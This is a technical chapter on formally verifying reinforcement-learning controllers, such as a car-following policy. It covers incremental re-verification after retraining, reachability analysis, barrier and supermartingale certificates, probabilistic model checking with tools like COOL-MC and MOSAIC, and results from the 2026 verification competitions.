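Quantisation and pruning are meant to make a network smaller or faster without changing its behavior, whereas reinforcement learning is meant to change that behavior. Suppose the first network imitated the baseline, which brakes at full force when the gap is 15 m and the closing speed is 10 m/s, and the next network learned to coast in that state. Their outputs would differ by 5 m/s², and a proof that they differ by no more than that would be of little use.

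Differential verification therefore has the same weakness as the earlier method of bounding how far a network departs from the old controller, and it is poorly suited to a policy that has just learned something new. It suits the next step, when the engineers compress a verified policy to run on the car's computer.

IVAN is more promising for retraining because it does not require the old and new networks to give similar outputs. The IVAN paper argues that even random changes of 2% alter a network more than quantisation, pruning and fine-tuning do in practice, so IVAN should also help after fine-tuning. But the paper mentions fine-tuning mainly as motivation, and its main experiments cover only quantisation and random changes. Reinforcement learning can also run for hundreds of thousands of steps, and its changes can reinforce one another, whereas random changes partly cancel. It is not yet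 known how much time IVAN would save on a retrained policy.

The engineers can find out which search is faster for their own network by running one from the old tree and another from scratch at the same time. This carries little risk because both give valid proofs, so they can accept whichever finishes first.

### Repeated queries about one network

Elsaleh and colleagues published an incremental method in 2026 for a different situation, in which the network stays the same and the query changes. During a search, their verifier records *conflicts*, which are combinations of on and off units that cannot produce a violation, and it skips them in later queries. They prove that this is sound if the later query uses the same network and its sets of inputs and forbidden outputs are both no larger than before.

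Reuse made verification up to 1.9 times faster in three applications, including finding how far an input can change before a network's answer changes. For the car, reuse could help engineers who test smaller and smaller ranges of gaps to find where a policy breaks the rule.

Keeping the conflicts after training would be wrong. With the last constant at −0.8, the verifier can record that no violation occurs while both units are on. The record still holds if the engineers narrow the range to 11.0 to 11.2 m. But once training changes the constant to −0.4, every violation in the range occurs with both units on. A verifier that kept the old record would skip them all and report a false proof.

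*Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues, 2022) describes a verifier that reuses proofs between different sets of inputs to one network. The verifier stores a set of values at an intermediate layer after proving that they all lead to the required output. If the values from a new query all fall inside that set, the verifier can stop there, since it has already checked the remaining layers. On one classifier of handwritten digits, about 82% of the sampled queries about images with a small altered patch fell inside a stored set by the fourth layer. Such a proof depends only on the weights in later layers, so it would remain valid after training that changed only earlier ones, but reinforcement learning normally adjusts all layers.

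### The size of network that current tools handle

The networks in the 2026 competition's benchmarks range from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The benchmarks can include networks that the tools fail to verify, since a tool that runs out of time on a query just earns no points for it. The upper figure therefore does not show that verification works reliably at that size.

The number of parameters is also a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest network classifies images, and its queries range from those that allow a change to a single pixel to those that allow slight changes to all 150,528 input values. The competition's vision transformers have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters because the team that proposed them considered this type so hard to verify that it cut them down to two or three layers.

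The aircraft collision-avoidance networks are the closest to the car's, with about 13,000 parameters and five inputs. The larger car network from the earlier case study has about as many parameters but only two inputs. The competition allows six hours for 186 queries about the aircraft networks, or just under two minutes each. Current tools can handle policies of this size, though a single network can take thousands of queries, as in the earlier case studies.

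The competition's new query format, VNN-LIB 2.0, may simplify the work. It can express nonlinear conditions, like those in the car's envelope, and queries about several networks at once, such as an old policy and its replacement. One new benchmark has 50 queries about adaptive cruise control with nonlinear conditions. Ladner and colleagues report that the tools could handle most benchmarks in the new format, and used the older format for anything they did not support.

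Verifiers are programs, and they have bugs too. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, did most of the work on the second-placed tool, vibecheck, over two months.

A tool's "unsat" result is not always a proof. One entrant, SobolBox, can print "unsat" after sampling the network's outputs and searching for extreme values, and its developer describes these results as high-confidence but unsound. For large networks, another entrant, NNV, can switch to a statistical method that gives only a probabilistic guarantee. Engineers who want a deterministic guarantee need to record which method produced the answer and the tool's version and settings.

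## Checking the policy and its environment together over time

Suppose a network verifier has proved that the car's policy never accelerates at gaps from 11.0 to 11.4 m when the closing speed is 10 m/s. A policy that brakes at 0.3 m/s² throughout that range passes the check. One decision later the gap is about 10 m, where the rule does not apply. If the policy coasts there, no later braking can prevent a crash. The control envelope prevents this. Without one, rules about single decisions may not guarantee long-run safety, so the engineers have to analyze the network and the car's motion together.

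Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021), in *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, tried a shortcut on three control problems. They worked out from the network alone the ranges of readings that could trigger each action, then put those ranges into a model of the environment. For every policy, the check was either inconclusive or ran out of time.

A joint analysis can also help engineers who do have an envelope. The policy that always brakes at 30 m but outputs nonsense at 10.3 m fails the envelope query. A joint analysis that follows the car from its real starting states might find that the car never reaches 10.3 m, and could then prove the policy safe from those states.

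### Following a set of states

*Reachability analysis* starts from a set of states. The program bounds the actions the policy can take in that set, uses those bounds to compute a set containing every state that can follow, and repeats both calculations from the new set. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, no run from the starting set violates the property within the number of steps computed. The sets usually include states that no run can reach, so an unsafe state in one of them does not prove that the policy is unsafe.

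Suppose that, in the range that matters here, the car's network computes

a = 0.5(p − 5) − v,

and the program clips the result to between −5 and 2 m/s². This policy aims for a gap of 5 m. The car starts 20 to 21 m behind, closing at 9 to 10 m/s. The simplest method keeps one range for the gap and one for the closing speed, which together form a box.

Braking in the first box is hardest at the smallest gap and highest speed, where the acceleration is 0.5 × 15 − 10 = −2.5 m/s². It is gentlest at the largest gap and lowest speed, where the acceleration is 0.5 × 16 − 9 = −1 m/s². After a tenth of a second, the closing speed is therefore between 9 − 0.25 = 8.75 and 10 − 0.1 = 9.9 m/s. The next rows of the table come from the same calculation.

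| Time | Gap | Closing speed | Acceleration | Width of speed range | True width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20.0 to 21.0 m | 9.00 to 10.00 m/s | −2.50 to −1.00 m/s² | 1.00 m/s | 1.00 m/s |
| 0.1 s | 19.0 to 20.1 m | 8.75 to 9.90 m/s | −2.90 to −1.19 m/s² | 1.15 m/s | 0.95 m/s |
| 0.2 s | 18.0 to 19.3 m | 8.46 to 9.78 m/s | −3.27 to −1.33 m/s² | 1.32 m/s | 0.90 m/s |
| 0.3 s | 17.0 to 18.4 m | 8.13 to 9.65 m/s | −3.62 to −1.42 m/s² | 1.51 m/s | 0.85 m/s |

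The true range of speeds shrinks because the policy brakes harder when the car is closing faster. The calculated range grows because the method doesn't track this connection and combines the highest speed with the gentlest braking, although no car in the box does both. This error accumulates with each new box. After 22 steps, or 2.2 seconds, the box includes a gap of zero and the check fails, although a car from this starting set never comes closer than about 3.6 m.

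### Splitting the starting set

The engineers can halve both starting ranges and analyze the four smaller boxes separately. After three steps, the four results together cover a range of speeds 1.18 m/s wide instead of 1.51, which removes half of the excess. But the box that starts with the smallest gaps and highest speeds still reaches a gap of zero after 2.6 seconds, so doing four times the work delays that point by 0.4 seconds.

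The amount of computation rises steeply with the number of state variables. Halving every range once gives four boxes for the car, but 4,096 for a drone with 12 state variables.

As with single decisions, carrying formulas instead of ranges helps more. After one step, the closing speed is exactly 0.9v + 0.05p − 0.25, where p and v are the starting values. This formula accounts for faster cars braking harder, so a program that keeps it finds the true widths in this example. Programs still have to approximate, because real networks have units that switch on and off and real motion can follow curved equations, but the errors usually grow more slowly than with ranges.

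### Results from the 2026 competition

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools handled 12 closed-loop problems. One of them, CROWN-Reach, extends α,β-CROWN, the leading verifier for single decisions. CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models of the motion, which are polynomials with an error bound.

The problem closest to the running example involves a cruise controller with five layers of 20 units. The car ahead suddenly slows down, and the controller must keep a safe distance for five seconds, or 50 decisions. All four tools proved that it does, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds. The proof covers only those five seconds. It allows initial gaps from 79 to 100 m, but each car's initial speed varies by only 0.2 m/s.

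Three verification tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach, proved that a network steering a pendulum was safe, but a fourth, immrax, found a violation. The first three modeled a controller that updates its action every 0.05 seconds, whereas immrax modeled one that updates continuously. The modeled control rate therefore has to match the installed system's, even if a faster rate seems harmless.

Another problem compares two networks of the same size that steer a robot around an obstacle. One was trained with standard reinforcement learning, the other on whole sets of states instead of single states. CORA needed 412 seconds for the standard network and 2.3 seconds for the set-trained one. CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 640 pieces for the standard network and 25 for the set-trained one. JuliaReach could prove only the set-trained network safe. Engineers who expect to re-verify a policy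 can therefore save a lot of work by choosing a training method that makes the policy easier to verify.

The 12 problems were the same as in 2025, and so were nearly all the outcomes. The main improvement was speed. JuliaReach's time on a double pendulum, for example, fell from 40 minutes to 14.

### Training for a longer provable horizon

*Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2024) makes verification part of training. The program starts with a policy from an existing safe-training method and extends the horizon one step at a time. At stage k, it computes boxes for the states k steps ahead and adds a penalty to the training objective if a box overlaps the unsafe region. It also keeps a list of starting regions that came close to a violation at earlier stages, so that training on step 30 does not undo the result for step 10.

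This may still leave some starting states without a proof. The program groups them by the kind of violation and trains a separate copy of the policy for each group. The deployed system then selects a policy based on its starting state. Lane following needed only one policy, vehicle avoidance needed two, and the two-dimensional drone needed up to four.

The table compares the results with the best of five other training methods. The number of steps is the longest horizon for which the verifier could prove every starting state safe.

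| Task | State variables | Steps, other methods | Steps, Wu and colleagues | Best reward, other methods | Reward, Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 8 | 80 | 383 | 214 |
| Avoiding moving vehicles | 4 | 13 | 50 | 393 | 401 |
| 2D drone, fixed obstacles | 6 | 14 | 50 | 411 | 401 |
| 2D drone, moving obstacles | 6 | 8 | 50 | 374 | 364 |
| 3D drone, fixed obstacles | 12 | 4 | 15 | 145 | 122 |

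On the 2D drone task with moving obstacles, the other methods' policies stayed safe for 500 steps from more than 99% of sampled starting states, but the verifier could prove safety for at most eight steps. This gap comes partly from loose bounds and partly from the few starting states that do lead to a violation. In the same kind of test, the policies from Wu and colleagues had no violations on any task.

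In what Wu and colleagues call incremental verification, the program can bound step 50 by starting from the box it has already computed for step 40, instead of analyzing all 50 steps at once. This saves memory and, they report, a significant amount of time. The method does not reuse a proof about an older policy. After more training, the program has to recompute the boxes from the first step, because each one depends on the policy's earlier actions.

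The guarantee also holds only for a model in which a second neural network predicts how the car or drone moves. It does not cover errors in those predictions.

### Invariants computed for a trained network

A finite reachability calculation can sometimes guarantee safety with no time limit. Bacci and colleagues compute the sets of reachable states step by step until a new set lies entirely inside the sets already found. No new states can appear after that, so the sets together form an invariant. If they contain no unsafe state, the policy is safe forever in the model.

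The shape of the sets determines whether the calculation ends. In the car-following model, the state includes the position of both cars along the road. A box bounds each position separately and doesn't capture the distance between the cars, so it soon includes states in which they collide. An octagon also bounds sums and differences of variables, which preserves the distance. But it still bounds the positions, and since the cars keep driving, every new set lies further down the road and never falls inside an old one.

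Bacci and colleagues therefore chose a custom shape that bounds the distance between the cars, their difference in speed, the speed of the car ahead and the rear car's acceleration, but ignores the cars' positions on the road. With this shape, their program proved 20 of 22 trained policies safe within the 300-second time limit. On average, a successful proof took 171 seconds and needed 467 steps, or about 47 seconds of driving, before the sets stopped growing.

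When the readings of distance and speed could each be wrong by up to 0.05 units, the program proved only 5 of the 22 policies safe. The paper concludes that only a few remained safe, but the method cannot prove a policy unsafe, so some of the other 17 may also be safe.

The paper's starting values also seem to contain an error. They allow a car to be 30 m behind and closing at 8 m/s, but stopping from that speed at the model's braking limit of 1 m/s² takes 32 m. No policy could be safe from there, so the proofs must have used different values from those in the text.

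After further training, the engineers have to compute new sets, but they can keep the shape. Bacci and colleagues used one shape for all 22 car policies. Finding that shape was the part that required human insight.

### Certificates and the condition that contains the policy

The engineers can also propose an invariant directly and then check it. A *barrier function* V assigns a number to every state, low for states the system may visit and high for unsafe ones. Let f(x, a) be the state that follows action a in state x, and let π(x) be the policy's action in state x. V certifies safety if it meets three conditions for some threshold β.

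| Condition | Formula | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Start | V(x) ≤ β for every starting state | The starting states |
| Danger | V(x) > β for every unsafe state | The property |
| Step | If V(x) ≤ β, then V(f(x, π(x))) ≤ β | The policy and the environment model |

The system starts at or below the threshold, no step takes it above the threshold, and every unsafe state is above it, so checking single steps gives a guarantee without a time limit, as with the envelope. If the property must also hold between decisions, as it must for the car, the proof needs a bound on the motion during each step.

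Only the step condition contains π. Training changes neither the starting states nor the property, so the start and danger conditions still hold for the old certificate V. The engineers should therefore first check whether V satisfies the step condition with the new network.

For the car, V = v²/(2B) − p works as a barrier. V is the negative of the spare distance, so the car has room to stop when V is below 0. V = 0 counts as unsafe here. At a gap of 11.2 m and a closing speed of 10 m/s, V is −1.2. If the new policy coasts, V rises to −0.2 and the step condition holds. If it accelerates at 2 m/s², V rises to +0.21 and the condition fails.

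A safe policy can fail the step condition because the old V may describe how the old controller behaved. For example, V = 11 − p with β = 0 expresses the baseline's minimum gap of 11 m, so a policy that safely follows at 4 m fails the step condition. The engineers can then look for a new V while keeping the policy fixed. Some tools do this by training V as a neural network, using a solver to find counterexamples and retraining V on them. The engineers also need to recheck the start and danger conditions, since these depend on V.

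Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, distinguish two kinds of invariant set. A set is *control invariant* if, from every state in it, some sequence of actions keeps the system inside. It is *forward invariant* under a given controller if the actions that controller takes keep the system inside. The set of states in which the car has room to stop is control invariant whatever the policy, but only forward invariance under the new policy proves that policy safe.

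In continuous time, checking the edge of a suitably smooth set is enough, because the system cannot leave the set without crossing its edge. A computer that updates the controls ten times a second can take the car from well inside the set to outside it in one step, so the step condition has to hold throughout the set.

### Certificates for a spacecraft controller

A barrier proves that a system stays out of danger, but a spacecraft that never moves could satisfy it too. A *Lyapunov function* shows that a system approaches a goal, because its value falls over time. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, combine the two by using a stricter step condition:

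V(x) − V(f(x, π(x))) ≥ ε for every state outside the goal with V(x) ≤ β,

where ε is a fixed positive number. If V also has a lower limit, it cannot keep falling forever, so the system must eventually reach the goal.

They applied this to a simulated spacecraft that docks with another in two dimensions, under a speed limit that falls as it gets closer. After ordinary reinforcement learning, most networks docked in nearly all of 4,000 test runs, but they obeyed the speed limit less reliably. A network with two layers of 32 units obeyed it in 5% of runs, one with two layers of 64 in every run, and one with two layers of 200 in 92%. Docking took at least 50 steps on average, which the researchers considered too many for a verifier that needs a copy of the network for each step.

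They therefore jointly trained a policy with two layers of 20 units and a certificate network with two layers of 30. A verifier searched for counterexamples, and the program added states near them to the training data and retrained both networks. This loop ran until the verifier found no counterexample or 12 hours had passed.

The basic version succeeded only once in 25 attempts, in the smallest starting region, where the spacecraft is within 1 m of the target along each axis. The first of two improvements was to fix V by hand in the goal and in the unsafe region, so the network had to learn V only for the states in between. The method then worked for starts up to 3 m away along each axis, although only two of five attempts succeeded at that distance.

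They then built a chain of policies, each with its own certificate. The first policy docks from nearby. The second only has to reach the region where the first is certified to succeed, and each later policy extends the chain outwards in the same way. A chain of five covered starting positions up to 11 m away along each axis. The reported time of 5.7 hours counts only the fastest of five attempts at each stage. With an average attempt at the last stage instead, the total was 7.7 hours.

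This method's loop changes the policy as well as the certificate, so engineers have to measure the policy's performance again afterwards. To keep the trained policy unchanged, they can train only the certificate, but a suitable one may not exist.

### What makes these checks fail

Systems with many state dimensions are hard to verify because splitting the starting set takes so much computation. In the 2026 competition, CORA verified a drone with 12 state variables in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach succeeded only after reducing the starting ranges to a hundredth of their width. Wang and colleagues recommend numerical methods for low-dimensional systems with known equations, and learned certificates for larger ones. A learned certificate proves nothing until a verifier has checked its conditions, and that check also becomes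 harder as the system grows.

Errors build up more over long horizons and with frequent decisions. One competition problem requires a controller to balance a pole on a cart for ten seconds, with a decision every 0.02 seconds. The only reported proof came from CORA and required reducing all four starting ranges to 40% of their width, which leaves 2.6% of the original set. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the frequent decisions made the bounds too loose. If engineers can find an invariant or a certificate, they can avoid the long calculation.

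The property itself can be difficult to verify. No tool in the competition solved a spacecraft docking problem with the same speed limit as in the study by Mandal and colleagues. The cause, according to the competition's report, was the nonlinear formula for that limit. Mandal and colleagues replaced the formula with linear approximations. They also used a much smaller network and started the spacecraft at most 11 m away along each axis, while the competition's spacecraft starts 70 to 106 m away.

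The competition's networks have at most 12 inputs and about a thousand units, so these benchmarks do not cover camera input. A camera-based policy would need a formula linking states to images, as it would for the envelope query, but here errors in that formula would also affect every later step.

All of these methods also need a model of how the system moves. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists correct and useful abstractions of the environment as a current challenge for verifying reinforcement learning. If the engineers know the model's largest possible error, they can include it at every step. For example, if the car's acceleration can differ from the command by up to 0.5 m/s² in either direction, the box calculation widens the speed range by another 0.1 m/s at each decision. A large error can therefore make the check fail even if the policy is safe. If nobody can bound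 the error, the proof applies only to the model.

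## Computing the probability of failure from a model

The proofs for the car's policy assume that its brakes work. If the brakes could ignore any number of commands in a row, a worst-case analysis would reject every policy, because a car closing in on something ahead will crash if it never brakes. The analysis therefore could not distinguish a policy that crashes once in 27 years from one that crashes every few months. Engineers who know how often the brakes fail can instead calculate the probability of a crash.

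### Brakes that ignore one command in a hundred

Suppose the brakes fail to respond to a command with probability 0.01, independently each time. When they don't respond, the car coasts for half a second while the brake unit resets. Once they respond, they stay on at full force until the gap stops shrinking.

The car starts 50 m back and closes at 10 m/s, so each ignored command shortens the gap by 5 m, and the car needs a gap of more than 10 m to stop. The baseline first brakes at 22 m, while the trained policy follows more closely and first brakes at 16 m.

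| | Baseline | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Gap at the first brake command | 22 m | 16 m |
| Gap after one ignored command | 17 m | 11 m |
| Gap after two | 12 m | 6 m, too little to stop |
| Gap after three | 7 m, too little to stop | – |
| Probability of a crash per approach | 0.01³, or one in a million | 0.01², or one in ten thousand |

Both policies pass a check that assumes working brakes, since both coast only when the gap is more than 11 m, but the trained policy is a hundred times as likely to crash. With 100 such approaches a day, the baseline would crash about once every 27 years on average, and the trained policy about once every 100 days.

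The baseline's proof did not depend on the doubled distances, but they happened to protect the car against brake faults. Training with a reward for shorter gaps removed part of that protection.

### From a decision process to a Markov chain

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is a model that lists the possible states, the actions available in each state and, for each action, the probabilities of the next states. It doesn't specify which action to take. A fixed policy does, so combining the two gives a *Markov chain*, in which each state has just one set of probabilities for the next state.

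At a gap of 17 m and a closing speed of 10 m/s, the car's MDP has two actions, coasting and braking. Coasting always leads to a gap of 16 m. Braking stops the car with probability 0.99 and leads to a gap of 12 m with probability 0.01. The baseline brakes here and the trained policy coasts, so the two policies produce different Markov chains from the same MDP.

A policy that picks its actions randomly also produces a chain. As *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) explains, the chain's probabilities combine the randomness of the policy with that of the environment. If the policy chooses to brake 90% of the time in some state and the brakes work 99% of the time, the car brakes there with probability 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891. The engineers therefore have to build the chain using the same rule for picking actions, greedy or random, that the installed system uses.

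A *probabilistic model checker* is a program that calculates the probability of reaching a failure state in such a chain. Let x(s) be that probability from state s. It is 1 in a failure state and 0 in any state from which failure is impossible. For every other state,

x(s) = sum over next states s′ of P(s, s′) × x(s′),

where P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′. For the baseline, x is 0.01 at 12 m, 0.01 × 0.01 at 17 m and 0.01 × 0.0001 at 22 m. The car always coasts from 50 m to 22 m, so the probability at 50 m is also one in a million. In a chain with loops, the values depend on one another, and the program solves all the equations together. For a horizon of k steps, it works backwards from the last step.

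If the MDP is small enough, the model checker can also find the lowest and highest probability of failure that any policy could have. In the car's model, the lowest is 10⁻¹⁶, for a policy that brakes at 50 m and crashes only after eight ignored commands in a row. The highest is 1, for a policy that never brakes.

### Building only the states that the policy reaches

An MDP may have far more states than one policy can reach. COOL-MC, a tool that connects trained policies to the model checker Storm, therefore starts from the initial state and runs the policy to get its action. It adds only the states that can follow that action, then repeats this for each new state. When no new states appear, Storm calculates the probability of failure on the resulting Markov chain.

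*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applies this to a policy that picks doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for simulated intensive-care patients. The MDP has 717 states and 25 actions. Over all possible policies, the probability of survival ranges from 0.633 to 0.8751, and the trained policy reaches the maximum. This is unsurprising, because the network first learned to copy an optimal policy, and a filter then replaced every suboptimal action during further training. The policy can reach all 717 states, so the chain is smaller than the MDP only in its number of transitions, 35,045 compared with 112,821.

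Gross also removed one input at a time and recalculated the probability of survival, which revealed a weakness that the survival figure alone did not show. The policy relied mostly on the dose of fluids from the previous four hours rather than on the patient's changing condition, so it might do badly on patients unlike those in the model.

After further training, the engineers can keep the MDP and the property, but they have to build a new chain, because a policy that changes its action in even one state may reach states that were not in the old chain.

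The same tool detected an update that improved a policy's score but made it unsafe. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026), two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, wrote the weights of small policy networks directly as numbers. In one task, a taxi on a 5×5 grid must complete two jobs without ever carrying a passenger with less than 4 units of fuel. One of the written networks met this requirement with probability 1, although it picked an optimal action in only 37.9% of states. The language model then edited the weights to correct a list of mistakes. This raised the share of states with an optimal action to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0. The language model repaired the network in one round after receiving the model checker's result.

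As on Frozen Lake, one bad action on the route can break the requirement, even if the policy chooses well elsewhere. The property also has to cover the whole task. Six networks written for two jobs completed both with probability 1, but when Gross checked them on three jobs, two of them had probability 0 of completing the third.

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, let a language model choose the actions. Their tool describes each state in a prompt and turns the reply into an action. The language models have to run with a fixed random seed, and they generally did worse than policies trained with reinforcement learning.

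### Continuous states and the MOSAIC method

If the car can start anywhere from 50 to 51 m back, it has infinitely many possible gaps, so a chain with one state for each could never be completed. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, group the states into boxes. Their method, MOSAIC, is unrelated to the Mosaic tool for envelope queries.

MOSAIC needs a known, deterministic model of the environment and a *fault model*, which lists what may happen when the policy picks an action and the probability of each outcome. An action may fail and do nothing, or it may "stick" and run twice. MOSAIC starts with boxes that cover the starting states and works out the network's action in each one. If the network picks different actions within a box, MOSAIC splits the box by branch and bound until each part has a single action. For each outcome, it then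 calculates a box that contains every state the outcome can lead to, and it repeats this up to the horizon.

Suppose that, at a closing speed of 10 m/s, the trained network brakes at every gap up to 16 m except those between 10.8 and 11 m, where it wrongly coasts. It brakes throughout the box of gaps from 15.1 to 16 m. With probability 0.01, the brake command is ignored, which leads to a box from 10.1 to 11 m. MOSAIC splits that box at 10.8 m.

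| Part of the box | Network's action | What follows | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.1 to 10.8 m | Brake | A second ignored command leaves at most 5.8 m | 0.01 |
| 10.8 to 11 m | Coast | The gap falls to 10 m or less | 1 |

The program treats the two parts as two choices in a new finite MDP and takes the larger probability, which is 1. The bound for the starting box is therefore 0.01 × 1 = 0.01.

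This is always an upper bound. A real car's gap lies somewhere in the box, so its behaviour matches one of the choices, and the maximum over all choices is at least the probability for that one. The same argument applies at each earlier step. The boxes can also include gaps that no car reaches, and MOSAIC counts a whole box as failed if any state in it is a failure, both of which can only raise the bound.

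A car that starts at 15.9 m has a crash probability of 0.01, which equals the bound. For a car that starts at 15.5 m, the probability is 0.0001, so the bound is a hundred times too high. MOSAIC can *refine* the result by splitting starting boxes whose bounds are too high and rebuilding the part of the model that follows from them. Splitting this box at 15.8 m reduces the bound for the lower part to 0.0001.

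This car has a gap of 10.9 m while closing at 10 m/s only when there is a brake fault. A closed-loop analysis that assumed working brakes would therefore miss the flaw, but the envelope query would find it. Faults take a policy to states that were rare or absent in its training.

Bacci and Parker tested networks that balance a pendulum and a pole on a cart, with each action sticking with probability 0.2. For the pendulum, MOSAIC found a region of starting states with a failure bound of zero, and refinement enlarged that region. But the horizon was only seven steps. For the car, that would be 0.7 seconds, less than the two seconds it takes to brake from 10 m/s.

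### Policies that choose their actions at random

When a policy chooses its actions at random, the probabilities of those actions differ between states in the same box. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) therefore uses an *interval MDP*, in which each transition has a range of probabilities instead of a single number.

Suppose that in every state in a box, the network brakes with a probability between 0.90 and 0.97 and otherwise coasts. Suppose also that the probability of a later crash is 0.001 after braking and 0.2 after coasting. The solver uses the worst braking probability in the range, 0.90, which gives a crash probability of 0.90 × 0.001 + 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.0209. For a state where the network brakes with probability 0.97, the true crash probability is about 0.007.

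To find these ranges, the program calculates exact limits on the network's score for each action, then converts them into limits on the probabilities. If the range for any action is wider than a chosen threshold, the program splits the box, using 1,000 sampled states to find a good place to split. It can also use octagons or other shapes instead of boxes, and it can save time by merging a new set of states into an older one that contains it.

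The table shows selected results from both studies. In the 2022 study, the horizons were typically the longest that the program could check in three hours.

| Task | Steps | Upper bound on failure | Abstract states | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, sticky actions (2020) | 7 | Varies by starting region, zero in some | Up to 225,000 | About 50 min |
| Pole on a cart, sticky actions (2020) | 7 | Varies by starting region, near zero in many | Up to 75,000 | About 30 min |
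| Bouncing ball, octagons (2022) | 20 | 0 | 6,273 | 33 min |
| Bouncing ball, boxes (2022) | 20 | 0.63 | 7,796 | 30 min |
| Cruise control, tightest result (2022) | 7 | 0.031 | 16,899 | 152 min |
| Cruise control, loosest result (2022) | 7 | 0.62 | 3,776 | 29 min |
| Pendulum, random policy (2022) | 6 | 0.057 | 14,726 | 71 min |

The ball's policy is safe for 20 steps from the starting states in the table, but boxes with merging gave a bound of 0.63 on its probability of failure. For cruise control with octagons and no merging, reducing the permitted range of probabilities from 0.5 to 0.33 lowered the bound from 0.12 to 0.031 and almost tripled the running time. Even 0.031 is 310 times the trained car policy's risk in the brake example, so a method this loose could not have revealed that the risk had risen from one in a million to one in ten thousand.

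As with the car that accelerated at 11.2 m, a short horizon can hide danger in the cruise-control task. A car that starts 3 m behind another and is closing at 4 m/s cannot stop in time by braking at 1 m/s², but the crash may come after the seventh step. Engineers can catch such cases by counting every state without room to stop as a failure, not just states where the gap is zero.

### Certificates for random systems

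Barrier functions have a counterpart for systems that involve chance. A *supermartingale* is a random quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current value. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, use one to prove that a system reaches a goal without failing, with probability at least ρ. Their certificate V is never negative and meets three conditions:

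- V is at most 1 in every starting state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − ρ) in every unsafe state.
- In every state outside the goal where V is below 1/(1 − ρ), the expected next value of V is lower than the current one by at least a fixed amount ε.

With ρ = 0.9999, V would have to rise from 1 to 10,000 before a failure. The probability of this is at most one in ten thousand, because a higher probability would make the average value of V exceed 1, and that average starts at 1 or less and only falls.

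For the trained car policy, let V be 1 at 16 m, 100 at 11 m, 10,000 at 6 m and 0 once the gap stops shrinking. The expected next value is 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 100 = 1 at 16 m, and 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 at 11 m. Because the expected value never rises, the probability of a crash is at most one in ten thousand. Requiring the drop of ε would also prove that the car eventually reaches its goal, but the bound would be slightly weaker.

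The baseline's certificate V would be 1 at 22 m, 100 at 17 m, 10,000 at 12 m and 1,000,000 at 7 m. The trained policy coasts from 22 m to 17 m, so V rises from 1 to 100 without any fault. This violates the third condition, which, as with barriers, is the only one that contains the policy, so the engineers need a new V.

Badings and colleagues train V as a neural network. Their verifier checks V at grid points and uses a limit on how steeply V can change to cover the states in between. A function that rises from 1 to a million is steep and needs a very fine grid, so they work with its logarithm, which rises only from 0 to about 13.8. They also compute tighter limits on the steepness.

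On four tasks with two state variables, the new method proved a success probability of at least 99.9999% in 42 to 175 seconds on average. The paper's version of the older method could not prove more than 80% on two of these tasks and proved nothing on a third. With three variables, the new method reached 99.9999% on one task and 99.99% on another. With four variables, it reached 99.99% within 90 minutes in five of ten attempts. These bounds are tight enough to distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in ten thousand.

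As with the spacecraft controller, the training loop changes the policy, so the certificate covers only the changed version. The method also requires a policy whose action changes gradually with the state, which rules out a greedy choice between braking and coasting. Policies that had more reinforcement learning tended to take slightly longer to verify, which Badings and colleagues say may be a sign of overtraining for reward.

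Reinforcement learning often produces a *value function*, an estimate of the future reward from each state, which might serve as a certificate. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that with a suitable reward, a constant minus the exact value function is a valid certificate. So far the result covers only properties that hold with probability 1, and the experiments used small grid worlds. It doesn't cover the car with faulty brakes, which always has some chance of crashing. An estimated value function would also need checking before anyone relied on it.

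### Size, looseness and wrong probabilities

As in reachability analysis, the number of abstract states rises steeply with the number of state variables, which limits all of these methods. According to *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026), existing certificate methods for discrete-time systems are mostly low-dimensional because they divide the state space into cells. COOL-MC avoids states that the policy never reaches, but it needs a finite list of actions and a policy that uses only the current state. The largest model in the taxi study had 16,496 states. For larger systems, engineers can estimate the risk from sampled runs, but the estimate holds only with a given level of confidence.

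Like a failed reachability check, a high upper bound on the probability of failure does not show that a policy is dangerous. But if an exact calculation on a finite chain gives a probability above the limit, the policy breaks the requirement in the model.

The answer can still be wrong if the model's probabilities are wrong. If the brakes fail to respond to 2% of commands instead of 1%, the trained policy's risk is four times as high and the baseline's is eight times as high. An interval MDP could cover a range such as 0.5% to 2%, if someone can justify that range. Gross's sepsis study used an existing benchmark model, whose developers estimated its probabilities from hospital records from 2001 to 2012. Changes in treatment since then may make the results less relevant.

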